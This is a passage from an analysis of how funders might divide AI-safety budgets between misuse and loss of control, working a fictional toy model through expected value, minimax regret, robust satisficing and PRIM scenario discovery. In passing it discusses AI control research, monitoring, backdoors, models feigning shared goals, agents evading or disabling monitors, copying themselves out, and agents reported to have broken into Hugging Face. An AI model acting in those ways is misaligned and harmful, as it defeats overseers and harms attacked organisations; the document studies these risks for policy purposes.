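Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the foundation's resilience programme, comes close to this position. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he says the foundation chose areas that combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and writes that the foundation now sees this as only part of what society needs. But model safety is one of his four areas, so he doesn't rank misuse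 above loss of control.

The British government relies on the first premise when it explains its interest in biology. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) states that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register. The government's cyber programme illustrates the second premise. In two pilots, officials used advanced AI models to help find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

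The first premise is true of cyberattacks and the milder forms of loss of control, but not of a catastrophic biological attack with AI's help. As for the second, repairing a thousand weaknesses does not mean preventing a thousand attacks, because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain or whether attackers would have found the ones that officials fixed. It also matters who else would pay. Zaremba observes that large companies can already spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, which is why the foundation wants to help organisations that cannot.

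Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A funder who follows it will always prefer a vaccine programme to research that may produce nothing for five years, however bad the outcome the research is meant to prevent. Defenders can reply that without a way to measure progress, nobody can tell whether the money is producing any. They can add that faster vaccines and better disease surveillance would save lives in a natural outbreak, even if no one ever uses AI to make a pathogen. An alignment method for superhuman systems has no comparable use if such systems never arrive.

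The foundation's views deserve some caution because its wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success. This gives it a reason to favour treating AI like fire or electricity, as something useful that society must build protections against, over the view that the product itself may be too dangerous to build.

### The case for putting loss of control first

Resolution believes that artificial superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. It describes a race in which the companies building such systems have more resources and faster feedback than the researchers trying to make them safe. Another argument for putting loss of control first is that people who lose control of a superintelligence might never get it back, so they could not learn from the failure and do better next time.

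The other premises are that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, as UK AISI warns, and that new methods take time to develop. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* made a similar distinction, giving separate motivations for safety techniques that suit agents with nearly human abilities and for techniques that could scale to superintelligence. If the second kind takes years to develop, someone has to fund it before there is proof that anyone needs it.

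Coefficient has increased its spending on both AI safety and biosecurity, but some people want a greater focus on misaligned superintelligence. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* criticises recruitment and training efforts that split attention among many AI risks and leave out this one. The grantmaker is also sceptical of "control" research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, because the field's founders openly say it will not be enough for superintelligence.

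One reply is that an engineered pandemic would also be irreversible, at least for the people it killed. Supporters answer that the survivors would still run their own affairs and could prepare for the next pandemic, while people who had permanently lost control of AI could not. This answer holds for most pandemics, but not for one bad enough to end civilisation.

A harder objection is that the premises are in tension, because research with a long lead time will be late if superintelligence is only a few years away. Resolution proposes using AI to speed up the theory. It argues that the best systems can now make real theoretical progress, and that researchers can check theoretical work more reliably than work that only tries to raise a model's score on a test. A mathematical proof is easier to check than a claim about a model's character. But a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that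 no real AI system meets, and producing proofs faster doesn't make those assumptions more realistic.

No one knows whether $160 million will buy a solution, either. Resolution says that it may fail and instead find evidence of why alignment is hard, which would still be useful to a government deciding whether to let companies build more capable systems. Resolution is arguing for its own field, as the OpenAI Foundation is for its own approach. Coefficient's decision to hold back a third of the money suggests that the funder also has doubts, at least about how quickly a new organisation can grow.

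### The case against dividing the budget

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, proposes that people stop using the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that a criminal has to do most of the work while an AI model is only a tool, but once models can act as agents, the obvious way to misuse one is to tell it to do something by itself. An agent that a criminal sends to break into a bank differs at the start from one that decides to do so alone, but from then on the two behave much the same.

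He then argues that the technical work overlaps. Monitoring users for signs of bad intent requires much of the same machinery as monitoring the AI. Searching a model for a "backdoor", which someone has planted so that a certain input makes it behave very differently, resembles checking whether a model has been pretending to share its developers' goals. A hidden message from one AI that makes another do harm would be a kind of jailbreak, with an AI in place of the human.

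Ngo's last premise is that policy depends more on who has the AI than on whether a human or the AI is in charge. Keeping models out of terrorists' hands may be a reason not to publish them. But if the worst biological weapons come from states, which will have powerful AI anyway, publishing models might help the defenders. A misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is also a different problem from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo suggests that researchers and governments should instead think about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He argues that they can usually oppose such a group without knowing who leads it.

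British policy has moved some way in this direction. The Cabinet Office is considering protections against loss of control in a cybersecurity bill, alongside protections against human attackers.

But how an attack starts matters more than Ngo allows. If a criminal is giving the orders, a company can close the account and the police can make an arrest. Neither helps if the company's own agent is acting against its instructions. Ngo's account also leaves out misuse that involves no agent, such as a novice asking a chatbot how to grow a virus and then doing the laboratory work by hand. And he claims only "fairly strong analogies" between the technical problems, which doesn't mean that one solution will work for both. A tool that finds backdoors planted by an enemy may miss a goal that a model picked up in training.

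### Which measures serve both risks

How far Ngo is right depends on the measures. A simple test is to count a measure as shared if a funder would still pay most of its cost to address either risk alone.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against loss of control | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finds users who want help with an attack | Finds agents that exceed their instructions | Shared |
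| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Stops thieves from running the model without its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Shared |
| Independent evaluation | Tests how much a model helps an attacker | Tests whether a model evades oversight | Shared |
| Incident reporting | Warns other possible victims of an attack | Warns other developers of a failure | Shared |
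| Alignment theory | Little | Looks for methods that will still work on more capable systems | Loss of control only |
| Screening of DNA orders | Stops people from buying dangerous sequences | Little | Misuse only |

Monitoring can help against both misuse and loss of control, but only if it covers the company's own work as well as its users. Monitoring only customers would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

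Securing model weights also helps against both misuse and loss of control, but only partly. It does not stop a customer from misusing the model through the normal website or prevent a rogue deployment on the developer's own computers, and it comes too late for models whose developers have already published the weights.

Funders can support one independent institute to test models for both misuse and loss of control, but each risk needs some tests of its own. For either risk, the institute needs access to unreleased models and people who know how to test them. But a test of whether a model helps with growing a pathogen reveals little about whether it would disable its monitor. Hacking tests are useful for both risks, because criminals want that ability and the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on it. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises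 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to decide which biological outcomes matter most, then identify which abilities could lead to them, and only then design tests. This is sensible advice for a biosecurity programme, but it doesn't help CAISI decide how many of its staff should work on biology.

Incident reporting may be the clearest example of a measure that helps with both misuse and loss of control, since victims often cannot tell at first who or what is behind an attack. In the Hugging Face incident, a reporting system that asked victims to choose between the two at the outset would have got a wrong answer or none. The Cabinet Office plans to look at how organisations could report near misses as well as serious incidents, but still has to work out the details with Parliament and the operators of essential services.

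Alignment theory does little to prevent misuse, because an AI system that does exactly what its user intends will also do what a criminal intends. Developers can train the system to refuse harmful requests, and better theory might make those refusals more dependable. But a funder who worried only about misuse would fund filters and monitoring long before mathematical research on how future systems learn.

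DNA screening is the reverse case. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls on British ministers to urgently introduce "robust safeguards around DNA synthesis". Screening would stop an AI agent's order as well as a terrorist's, as Ngo could point out. But someone who worried only about loss of control would have little reason to start with DNA, because an AI system could escape human control in many ways that don't involve biology.

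A funder can therefore put the shared measures first without deciding which risk is worse, but it still has to choose how to split the rest of its budget. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about equal to all it had given to biosecurity so far in 2026. The £65 million that Britain will spend on disease surveillance and countermeasures could fund the Alignment Project twice. Staff are harder to move than money in the short run, since a mathematician cannot take over a DNA screening programme at short notice, but funders also decide which specialists to train.

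Spending everything on measures that help against both misuse and loss of control would avoid the choice between them, but it would leave gaps in the protection against each. For example, monitoring a company's models will not stop someone from ordering dangerous DNA with advice from a model that runs on their own computer. Monitoring also may not work on a future system that is better at hiding its behaviour than people are at detecting it.

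## Expected value, regret and robustness as rules for choosing a split

A funder that has paid for monitoring, secure model weights and the other shared measures still has to divide the rest of its budget between misuse and loss of control. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, only some of which require probabilities. The easiest way to compare the rules is to apply them to one example small enough to work by hand.

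### A small model of the split

Suppose the funder spends a share x of the remaining budget on misuse and the rest, 1 − x, on loss of control. The loss that remains is

L(x) = M · exp(−ax) + C · exp(−b(1 − x))

M is the size of the misuse risk, meaning the harm misuse would do if the funder spent nothing on reducing it, and C is the size of the loss-of-control risk, defined the same way. The tractability of misuse, a, and of loss of control, b, is how quickly spending reduces each risk. The exponential function, exp, gives spending diminishing returns. If a = 2, spending half the budget on misuse removes 63% of the harm from it, and spending the other half on misuse too removes only another 23% of the original harm.

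All the numbers are fictional, and none is an estimate of a real risk. The tractability of misuse, a, is always 2, while the other three quantities vary between three futures:

| Future | M | C | b | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Misuse is the larger risk, and money reduces both |
| F2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | Loss of control is the larger risk, and money reduces both |
| F3 | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | Loss of control is the larger risk, but money hardly reduces it |

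An 80/20 split gives 80% to misuse and 20% to loss of control. In F1 its remaining loss is 10 · exp(−1.6) + 2 · exp(−0.4), or 2.02 + 1.34, which is about 3.4. The same calculation for three splits gives these losses:

| Split | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 (misuse first) | 3.4 | 13.8 | 21.2 |
| 50/50 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 21.8 |
| 20/80 (loss of control first) | 7.1 | 5.4 | 23.7 |

If the funder knew which future was coming, it could work out the best split exactly. It would raise the share for misuse until a little more money did equal good on either side, which happens at

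x = (ln(aM / bC) + b) / (a + b)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a result below 0 means that misuse should get nothing. The best share for misuse is 90% in F1, nothing in F2 and 82% in F3. Loss of control is twice as large as misuse in F3, but most of the money should still go to misuse because it achieves more there. Two people who agree about how dangerous loss of control is can therefore want opposite splits, if one of them thinks research can reduce the danger and the other does not.

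This heavily simplified model puts both kinds of harm on one scale, although people disagree about how to compare them, and assumes that spending takes effect immediately. The funder chooses the split only once, whereas adaptive pathways would allow changes over time. Real analyses also consider thousands of futures instead of three.

### Expected value

A funder that is willing to give each future a probability can weight the losses by those probabilities and choose the split with the lowest total. Let p be the probability of F2, and suppose that F1 and F3 are equally likely. The expected losses are then:

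- 80/20: 12.3(1 − p) + 13.8p
- 50/50: 13.1(1 − p) + 8.1p
- 20/80: 15.4(1 − p) + 5.4p

The 80/20 split has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 12%, the 50/50 split when p is between about 12% and about 46%, and the 20/80 split when p is higher.

A rough range for the probability of F2 may therefore be enough to choose a split. One adviser might put it at 15% and another at 45%, and both would recommend 50/50. The assumption about the relative odds of F1 and F3 also matters little, because 50/50 is best whatever those odds are if the probability of F2 is between 16% and 42%.

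Advisers who disagree about F2 as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about an intelligence explosion would fall on opposite sides of a boundary and recommend different splits. But when an adviser's probability is near a boundary, choosing the wrong split adds little to the expected loss. An adviser who puts F2 at 55% expects a loss of 9.9 from 20/80 and 10.3 from 50/50, so agreeing to 50/50 would raise her expected loss by only 0.4.

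Climate researchers have used probabilities in this way. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of a tax and subsidies for new technology. They varied the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale, then mapped which policy did better, without committing to a forecast. The combination was preferable wherever both probabilities were moderate or large.

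For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome recommends the simpler approach of making one's best guess about the probabilities and then maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about this approach is that the best plan under one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. The model provides a mild example. A funder whose best guess for F2 is 10% would choose 80/20. If 10% is right, the funder does about 0.15 better than with 50/50, but if 40% is right, it does 1.8 worse. If the evidence fits 10% and 40% equally well, choosing 80/20 risks a much larger loss for a small gain.

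### Minimizing the worst loss

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities. It treats the choice as a game against nature, in which the decision-maker assumes that the worst outcome will follow whichever option they choose. The funder finds the worst possible loss under each split and picks the split with the smallest. The worst losses are 21.2 for 80/20, 21.8 for 50/50 and 23.7 for 20/80, so a funder following this rule picks 80/20.

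Wald's rule, though it sounds cautious, puts only a fifth of the money into loss of control, the larger danger. All three worst losses occur in F3, where money hardly reduces loss of control, so the only way to lower the total is to spend on misuse. Choosing 80/20 over 50/50 lowers the loss by about 0.5 in F3 but raises it by 5.7 in F2, and the rule gives that increase no weight. Under this rule, a study that ruled out F1 or F2 would also be worthless, because it would not change the choice as long as F3 remained possible.

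A common objection to the rule is that it depends only on the worst state of the world, however bad that state is. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examined the axioms that John Milnor used to justify the rule in 1954. They found that the axioms still lead to the rule if the possible results in different states overlap. But if the results in some states are always worse than in all the others, a decision-maker can ignore those states without violating the axioms.

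The model is such a case, because every loss in F3 is larger than every loss in F1 and F2. A funder could argue that F3 will be terrible whatever it does, and that it should choose for the futures in which it can make more difference. Without F3, the worst losses would be 13.8 for 80/20, 8.1 for 50/50 and 7.1 for 20/80, and the same rule would pick 20/80. The rule therefore picks 80/20 if the funder counts F3 and 20/80 if it doesn't, even though the splits differ by at most 2.5 in that future.

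### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and thought that the rule was far too pessimistic. He proposed measuring each option against the best that anyone could have done in the same state of the world. The difference is the option's regret:

regret(x, s) = L(x, s) − the smallest loss that any available option has in future s

The rule now known as minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the model, the regrets (calculated before rounding) are:

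| Split | F1 | F2 | F3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 50/50 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 20/80 | 3.7 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The minimax-regret split is 50/50. F3 no longer determines the choice, because most of the harm in F3 happens under every split and so does not count as regret. Some analysts measure regret as a percentage of the best result instead of as a difference from it, but 50/50 still has the lowest maximum regret in this example.

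Savage's main argument for minimax regret was about groups. He thought a single person always has some opinion about what is likely and can act on it. A committee may have no shared opinion, and minimax regret then offers a compromise that limits how much any member has to give up by their own estimate. Suppose three members of a foundation's board are each certain of a different future. If they agree on 50/50, the member who believes in F1 thinks it is 1.1 worse than the best choice, the one who believes in F2 thinks it is 2.7 worse, and the one who believes in F3 thinks it is 0.5 worse. A member who divides her probability among the three futures will think 50/50 is at most 2.7 worse than her favourite split.

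This argument suits deep uncertainty because the definition includes cases in which the parties cannot agree. Its weakness is that the most extreme opinion can determine the compromise, even if the evidence for it is poor. If a fourth member joined the board with an alarming theory, the others would have to either accommodate it or decide that it was unreasonable. That decision would be much like deciding which probabilities are reasonable.

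Savage lost faith in minimax rules. The 1954 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* already had a chapter of objections to them, and in the preface to the second edition (Savage, 1972) he counted them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical schools he had left. By then he thought personal probabilities were the best basis for any application of probability.

### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

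Regret depends on which options the funder compares. The funder might add a fourth option, with losses of 15 in F1, 4 in F2 and 25 in F3. This could be a crash programme on loss of control that gives so many researchers access to unprotected models that misuse becomes easier. It can't be an ordinary split, because even spending nothing would lose only 12 in F1.

The crash programme has a regret of 11.6 in F1, so minimax regret rejects it. But it does better in F2 than any of the three splits, which raises their regrets there:

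| Option | F1 | F2 | F3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 50/50 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 20/80 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Crash programme | 11.6 | 0 | 3.8 | 11.6 |

The 20/80 split now has the smallest maximum regret, so the funder moves most of its money from one risk to the other because of an option it does not want. A team that wanted more loss-of-control funding could cause this deliberately by proposing a plan it expected the board to reject.

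Expected value and minimizing the worst loss do not have this problem, because adding an option does not change the expected totals or worst losses of the others. The problem comes from combining regret with a maximum. Minimizing average regret would avoid it, because in each future regret subtracts the same number from every option's loss, which leaves the order of their averages unchanged.

Savage replied that menu dependence makes sense for a group. The board member who believes in F2 prefers the crash programme to everything else, so once it is available she gives up more by accepting 50/50, and a fair compromise should perhaps move towards her. This reply works only if the crash programme is a serious possibility, and it does not help a single decision-maker, who has nobody to compromise with.

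Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret in their 2003 book by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives they had. A minister facing a public inquiry has good reason to worry about this, because the inquiry might well ask why she rejected the crash programme. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that people have this desire but think it is much more important that irrelevant options don't change the result.

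Another response is to include every feasible option from the start, so that none are left to add later. If the funder can choose any share, minimax regret gives about 38% to misuse, with a largest regret of 2.0. The 50/50 result therefore came partly from considering only three splits. But nobody can list every programme a funder might invent, and the options tend to change during an analysis. Helgeson describes how analysts of deep uncertainty revise the options and the futures together as they learn. With minimax regret, each revision could change the relative ranking of plans that were not themselves revised.

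Options that no longer exist are also a problem for the regret rule. Suppose the crash programme was possible last year, but the researchers it needed have since taken other jobs. Including it on the menu leads to a 20/80 split, and leaving it out leads to 50/50. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether forgone options belong on the menu. They show that including them can explain some common patterns of behaviour, and identify when doing so guarantees a form of consistency over time.

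### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means seeking a result that is good enough in as many futures as possible. It might suit a funder who is willing to miss the best result in a given future as long as the result there is acceptable. Researchers who developed robust decision making at RAND recommend this rule for deep uncertainty, although they present their method as a way to reveal trade-offs rather than a formula for making the decision.

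The rule needs a definition of "good enough". RAND's researchers usually define it as having a small regret. If the funder accepts a regret of up to 3, then 50/50 is acceptable in all three futures and the other two splits in only two each. A funder could instead set a fixed limit on the loss itself, in which case the choice depends heavily on the limit:

| Largest acceptable loss | 80/20 is acceptable in | 50/50 is acceptable in | 20/80 is acceptable in | Choice |
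|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | F1 | F1 | F1, F2 | 20/80 |
| 10 | F1 | F1, F2 | F1, F2 | Tie |
| 21.5 | F1, F2, F3 | F1, F2 | F1, F2 | 80/20 |

In this example, minimax regret picks the 50/50 split, and so does expected value over a wide range of probabilities, but no fixed limit makes it the sole winner. The split does fairly well everywhere, but counting passes and failures gives no credit for a near miss. With a limit of 8, 50/50 fails in F2 by 0.1, and the rule treats this the same as the 80/20 split's failure by 5.8.

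Some fields already have an agreed limit for what is acceptable. Helgeson describes a simplified analysis of Boston's reservoirs that required a 95% chance of meeting the city's full demand in any given year. Engineers could then work out which changes in temperature and rainfall would cause the existing reservoirs to fail that standard. A funder of AI safety has no comparable standard. People may agree that human extinction is unacceptable, but they have no agreed limit for cyberattacks or for agents that escape their developers' control for a week.

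### Whether robustness hides probabilities

Any plan will look bad under some assumptions, so Mogensen and Thorstad trace the appeal of robustness to a more specific idea, that a choice should not depend on one probability assignment when many others would lead to a different choice. They argue that this idea counts against several other rules as well as against relying on best guesses. Suppose the evidence allows any probability for F2 from 10% to 50%, with F1 and F3 equally likely. A rule that permits every plan that is best somewhere in that range would permit all three splits, and a rule that permits only plans that are best everywhere in it would permit none. Under either rule, a small part of the range can determine whether a plan is permitted, regardless of how the plan compares in the rest.

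A supporter of robustness would rather say that 50/50 is best over most of the range, since it is best from 12% to 46%, but this requires the funder to decide how much each part of the range counts. If every percentage point counts equally, the funder seems to have assigned probabilities to the probabilities. Averaging them would give F2 a single probability of 30%, even though robustness is meant for people who don't have one.

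Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible way out. Probabilities apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact figure for F2, no number between 10% and 50% is correct, so a measure of how much of the range favours 50/50 is not a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also point out that researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists.

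This defence fails when the funder counts futures instead of probability assignments, as RAND's analysts more often do, because exactly one future will happen. Counting futures also makes the result depend on how the analyst divides them up. With an acceptable loss of 6, each of the three splits passes in one future. If the analyst divides F1 into two versions, one with slightly more cyberattacks and one with slightly fewer, 80/20 and 50/50 pass in two futures and 20/80 in one. Dividing F2 instead would put 20/80 ahead. Either division in effect gives one future more weight, although nothing about the world has changed.

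A funder can reduce this problem by stating how it chose the futures and checking whether other choices change the answer. This is more transparent than leaving the weights implicit, but it brings back some of the argument about probabilities.

### Why settle for "good enough"?

A decision rule can seek robustness without satisficing. In the 1960s M. K. Starr proposed the domain criterion, which chooses the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should count the assignments under which a plan is acceptable instead of those under which it is best.

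The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, defended it as a way to save the effort of searching. Someone selling a house cannot find every possible buyer, so it makes sense to set a price and accept the first offer that meets it. This does not explain why a funder that already has three splits to choose from should settle for one that is good enough rather than choose the best. To explain that, Mogensen and Thorstad turn to the theory of voting and treat each probability assignment as a voter.

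Starr's criterion chooses the split that is best over the largest share of possible probabilities. If F2's probability in the model can be anything from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each percentage point, the criterion chooses the 20/80 split, which is best over 54% of the range, compared with 34% for 50/50 and 12% for 80/20. Adding a 10/90 split, with losses of 8.5, 4.9 and 24.9, changes the choice to 50/50. The new split is best over 25% of the range, all of it taken from 20/80, which falls to 28%. The criterion no longer favours spending more on loss of control because two similar splits now divide the part of the range where that spending is best.

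Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter can back every acceptable candidate. If an expected loss of up to 12 is acceptable, the 50/50 split gets approval from 78% of the voters, 20/80 from 66% and 80/20 from none. Adding a 10/90 split, which gets 60%, takes no votes from the others. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters even more for policies than for elections, because planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

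If a plan counts as "good enough" when its regret is small, adding an option can change which plans are good enough, and the problem of the crash programme returns. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed limit and reject the usual RAND definition. They add that whether an event is a catastrophe doesn't depend on whether anyone could have avoided it. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be catastrophic even if people learned at the same moment that it had become inevitable. Regret would be zero in that case, just as 80/20 has zero regret in F3 despite a loss of 21.2.

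A fixed limit on acceptable loss can also remove F3 from the decision. If the limit is 10, every split exceeds it in F3, so F3 has no influence on the choice, even though 80/20 would prevent more harm there than 20/80. The same is true of any limit below about 21. A funder that uses a fixed limit should therefore also compare losses in futures where every split exceeds it, because a modest improvement may still be worth having.

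The voting argument does not fully justify satisficing either. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods need no threshold and might be better than approval voting. They also suggest treating robust satisficing as a requirement and using other grounds to choose among the plans that meet it. Otherwise the rule might allow a funder to choose a plan that is worse than another acceptable plan in every future. The methods also have no long-run track record yet, because they are recent and their effects on long-term policy will take decades to appear.

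### When measures of robustness disagree

Water planners have compared these rules on larger problems. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman, Reed and colleagues tested how much an analyst's decisions affect which water supply plan comes out best for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They varied how analysts generate the options, choose the futures, measure robustness and identify the important uncertainties. Different choices led to substantially different plans, and some common definitions of robustness ranked the plans in undesirable ways.

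Herman and colleagues recommend searching for options by computer instead of starting from a fixed list, which would also help because regret depends on which options are compared. To measure robustness, they favour satisficing, which means checking whether an option meets several requirements that analysts have drawn up carefully with the people affected. Their advice comes from one region, where residents and utilities could say what they needed from their water supply.

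McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared ten measures of robustness in three cases. The first had 72 plans for the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, and 125 futures. The second had 19 ways of operating Lake Como, Italy, to balance flood protection against irrigation, and 28 futures. The third had 11 plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, and 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two plans in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree about half the time.

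| Case and objective | Worst result and minimax regret | Average result and minimax regret | Best result and worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 46% | 95% | 49% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 98% | 95% | 49% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 90% | 94% | 68% |
| Waas, flood damage | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Waas, casualties | 89% | 89% | 82% |

The "average result" gives every future the same weight, so it is expected value with equal probabilities. It agreed closely with minimax regret in every case, which suggests that a planner without good probabilities may often make similar choices with either rule. The small model fits this pattern, since 50/50 also has the lowest expected loss if F1, F2 and F3 are equally likely.

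Ranking plans by their worst result gave much the same order as minimax regret everywhere except Adelaide. There, many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, meaning supply fell short of demand in every year. The rule therefore ranked them as equal, even if some did much better in other futures. F3 causes a similar problem in the model because the splits' worst results are close together, so comparing them shows little about how the splits differ in other futures.

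McPhail and colleagues trace such disagreements to three steps in calculating any measure of robustness. The analyst decides what to record for each future (the result itself, the regret, or whether the plan passed), which futures to use, and how to combine the recorded values into one number. Measures that differ in the last step, such as an average and a measure of spread, usually disagree most. How the plans compare also matters, because if one plan is better than another in every future, their ranking is the same under any measure.

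These comparisons are limited evidence for a funder, because two measures can agree on 95% of pairs and still put different plans first. None of the ten measures in the agreement figures was a satisficing measure, so the figures don't show how often the rule Herman and colleagues favour agrees with the others. Different rules don't always disagree. An earlier study by Lempert and Collins, summarized by McPhail and colleagues, found that expected utility, a precautionary approach and robust decision making gave similar results.

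McPhail and colleagues advise choosing a measure to fit the decision. They suggest satisficing when a plan must meet a firm requirement, such as keeping a city supplied with water, and regret when planners worry about paying for expensive infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. They would give more attention to extreme futures when the consequences of failure are worse.

This advice could support more than one rule when applied to AI. A health ministry that must keep hospitals running through a cyberattack has something like a firm requirement. A foundation whose board disagrees about loss of control has the kind of dispute for which Savage defended minimax regret. But the advice to look at extreme futures when failure would be severe leads towards F3, where the rule for avoiding the worst loss would put most of the money into work on misuse.

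Teams can also choose among respectable measures to favor their own work. In the model, a biosecurity team could argue for minimizing the worst loss, which gives 80/20, while a team that studies runaway agents could argue for setting the largest acceptable loss at 8, which gives 20/80. This would be harder if the teams had to agree on the measure, and on any limit it needs, before anyone calculated the results.

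## Scenario discovery and the conditions under which a split fails

Teams that cannot agree on how to measure robustness may still agree to look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They can do this with robust decision making, RAND's procedure for deep uncertainty. A funder might use it to test the 80/20 split, which gives misuse the larger share.

### From a plan to its failures

The procedure has six steps:

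1. Frame the decision. The parties list what they want, what they could do, what they do not know and how these things are connected. In the small model of the split, they want a low remaining loss and can choose the share for misuse. They do not know the size of misuse (M), the size of loss of control (C) or how quickly money reduces loss of control (b).
2. Simulate the plan. A computer calculates how it does in hundreds or thousands of futures. People who disagree can each add the futures they believe in.
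3. Mark the failures. The analysts decide what counts as failing and label every future as a failure or a success.
4. Find what the failures share. This step is called scenario discovery, and it produces a short description such as "loss of control is the larger risk, and money reduces it".
5. Show the trade-offs. The analysts compare plans inside and outside the conditions they have found, and work out how likely those conditions must be before another plan is better.
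6. Revise the plan. The parties change it to deal with the failures, then test the new version in the same way.

In practice people move back and forth between the steps, because a surprising failure often makes them reconsider what they want or which options they have.

Probabilities come in only at the fifth step, when the question about them is easier. In the small model, a board that could never agree on a figure for F2 might still agree that it is above about 12%, the point at which 80/20 stops being the best of the three splits.

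Real studies need far more than three futures. Robalino and Lempert's comparison of carbon taxes with technology subsidies used a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the history of the world economy from 1950 to 2000, then searched these for a set as varied as possible. The resulting 1,611 futures shared the same past, but their projected mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

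The third step matters because whether a split fails in a given future depends on how failure is defined. The 80/20 split loses 21.2 in F3, so it fails there if failure means a loss above 20. If failure means doing worse than a 50/50 split, it succeeds, because 50/50 loses 21.8 in the same future. The second definition is more useful to a funder choosing between those two splits, so the rest of this section uses it.

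### How PRIM finds a box

Analysts usually do scenario discovery with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published it in 1999 as a general way to find the parts of a dataset where some value is unusually high. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), for example, applied it to clinical data to find subgroups with outstanding outcomes. Researchers at RAND adapted it to look for failures, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method for policy analysts in 2010.

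PRIM searches for a "box", which is a range for each of a few uncertain factors, so anyone can check whether a future falls inside it. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives a made-up example of a box in which growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4.

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. PRIM starts with a box that holds all 1,000, so 20% of its contents are failures. If the analyst sets it to remove 5% at a time, it tests removing the 50 futures with the lowest value of the first factor, then the 50 with the highest, and does the same for every other factor. It then makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest percentage of failures. If 50 futures include only one failure, removing them leaves 199 failures in 950 futures, or 20.9%. PRIM repeats this until the box reaches the analyst's minimum size. It then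 tries "pasting" small slices back on, in case an earlier cut went too far. The method is patient because each cut removes little, so one poor cut does little harm.

After about 33 cuts the box might hold 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. Analysts judge it by two figures:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains: 150 / 200 = 75%.
- Density is the share of the box's contents that are failures: 150 / 180 = 83%.

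The box includes 30 futures in which the plan works. Outside the box, the plan fails in 50 of 820 futures, or about 6%, compared with 20% across all futures. The box therefore separates futures where the plan usually fails from those where it rarely does.

Analysts also want the box to be easy to interpret. They have no agreed measure of this, so they usually count the boxes and the uncertain factors that each one restricts. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each restricting two or three factors.

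The three aims conflict. Making a box larger captures more failures but usually includes more successes too. Analysts can often improve both coverage and density by adding conditions or boxes, but this makes the result harder to explain. Kwakkel (2018) points out in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM optimizes only for density. It records each box it produces along the way, and the analyst chooses among them afterwards.

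An analyst who picks the densest box could get a poor scenario. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reruns PRIM on the data from Bryant and Lempert's 2010 article, which has 882 futures, including 89 cases that the analysts wanted to explain. The box it finds has perfect density, since all 45 of its futures are among the 89, but it misses almost half the cases and needs conditions on six factors, which few ministers would remember. Ministers may not want the simplest box either, since users in two experiments preferred more accurate scenarios (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*).

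### Where the 80/20 split fails

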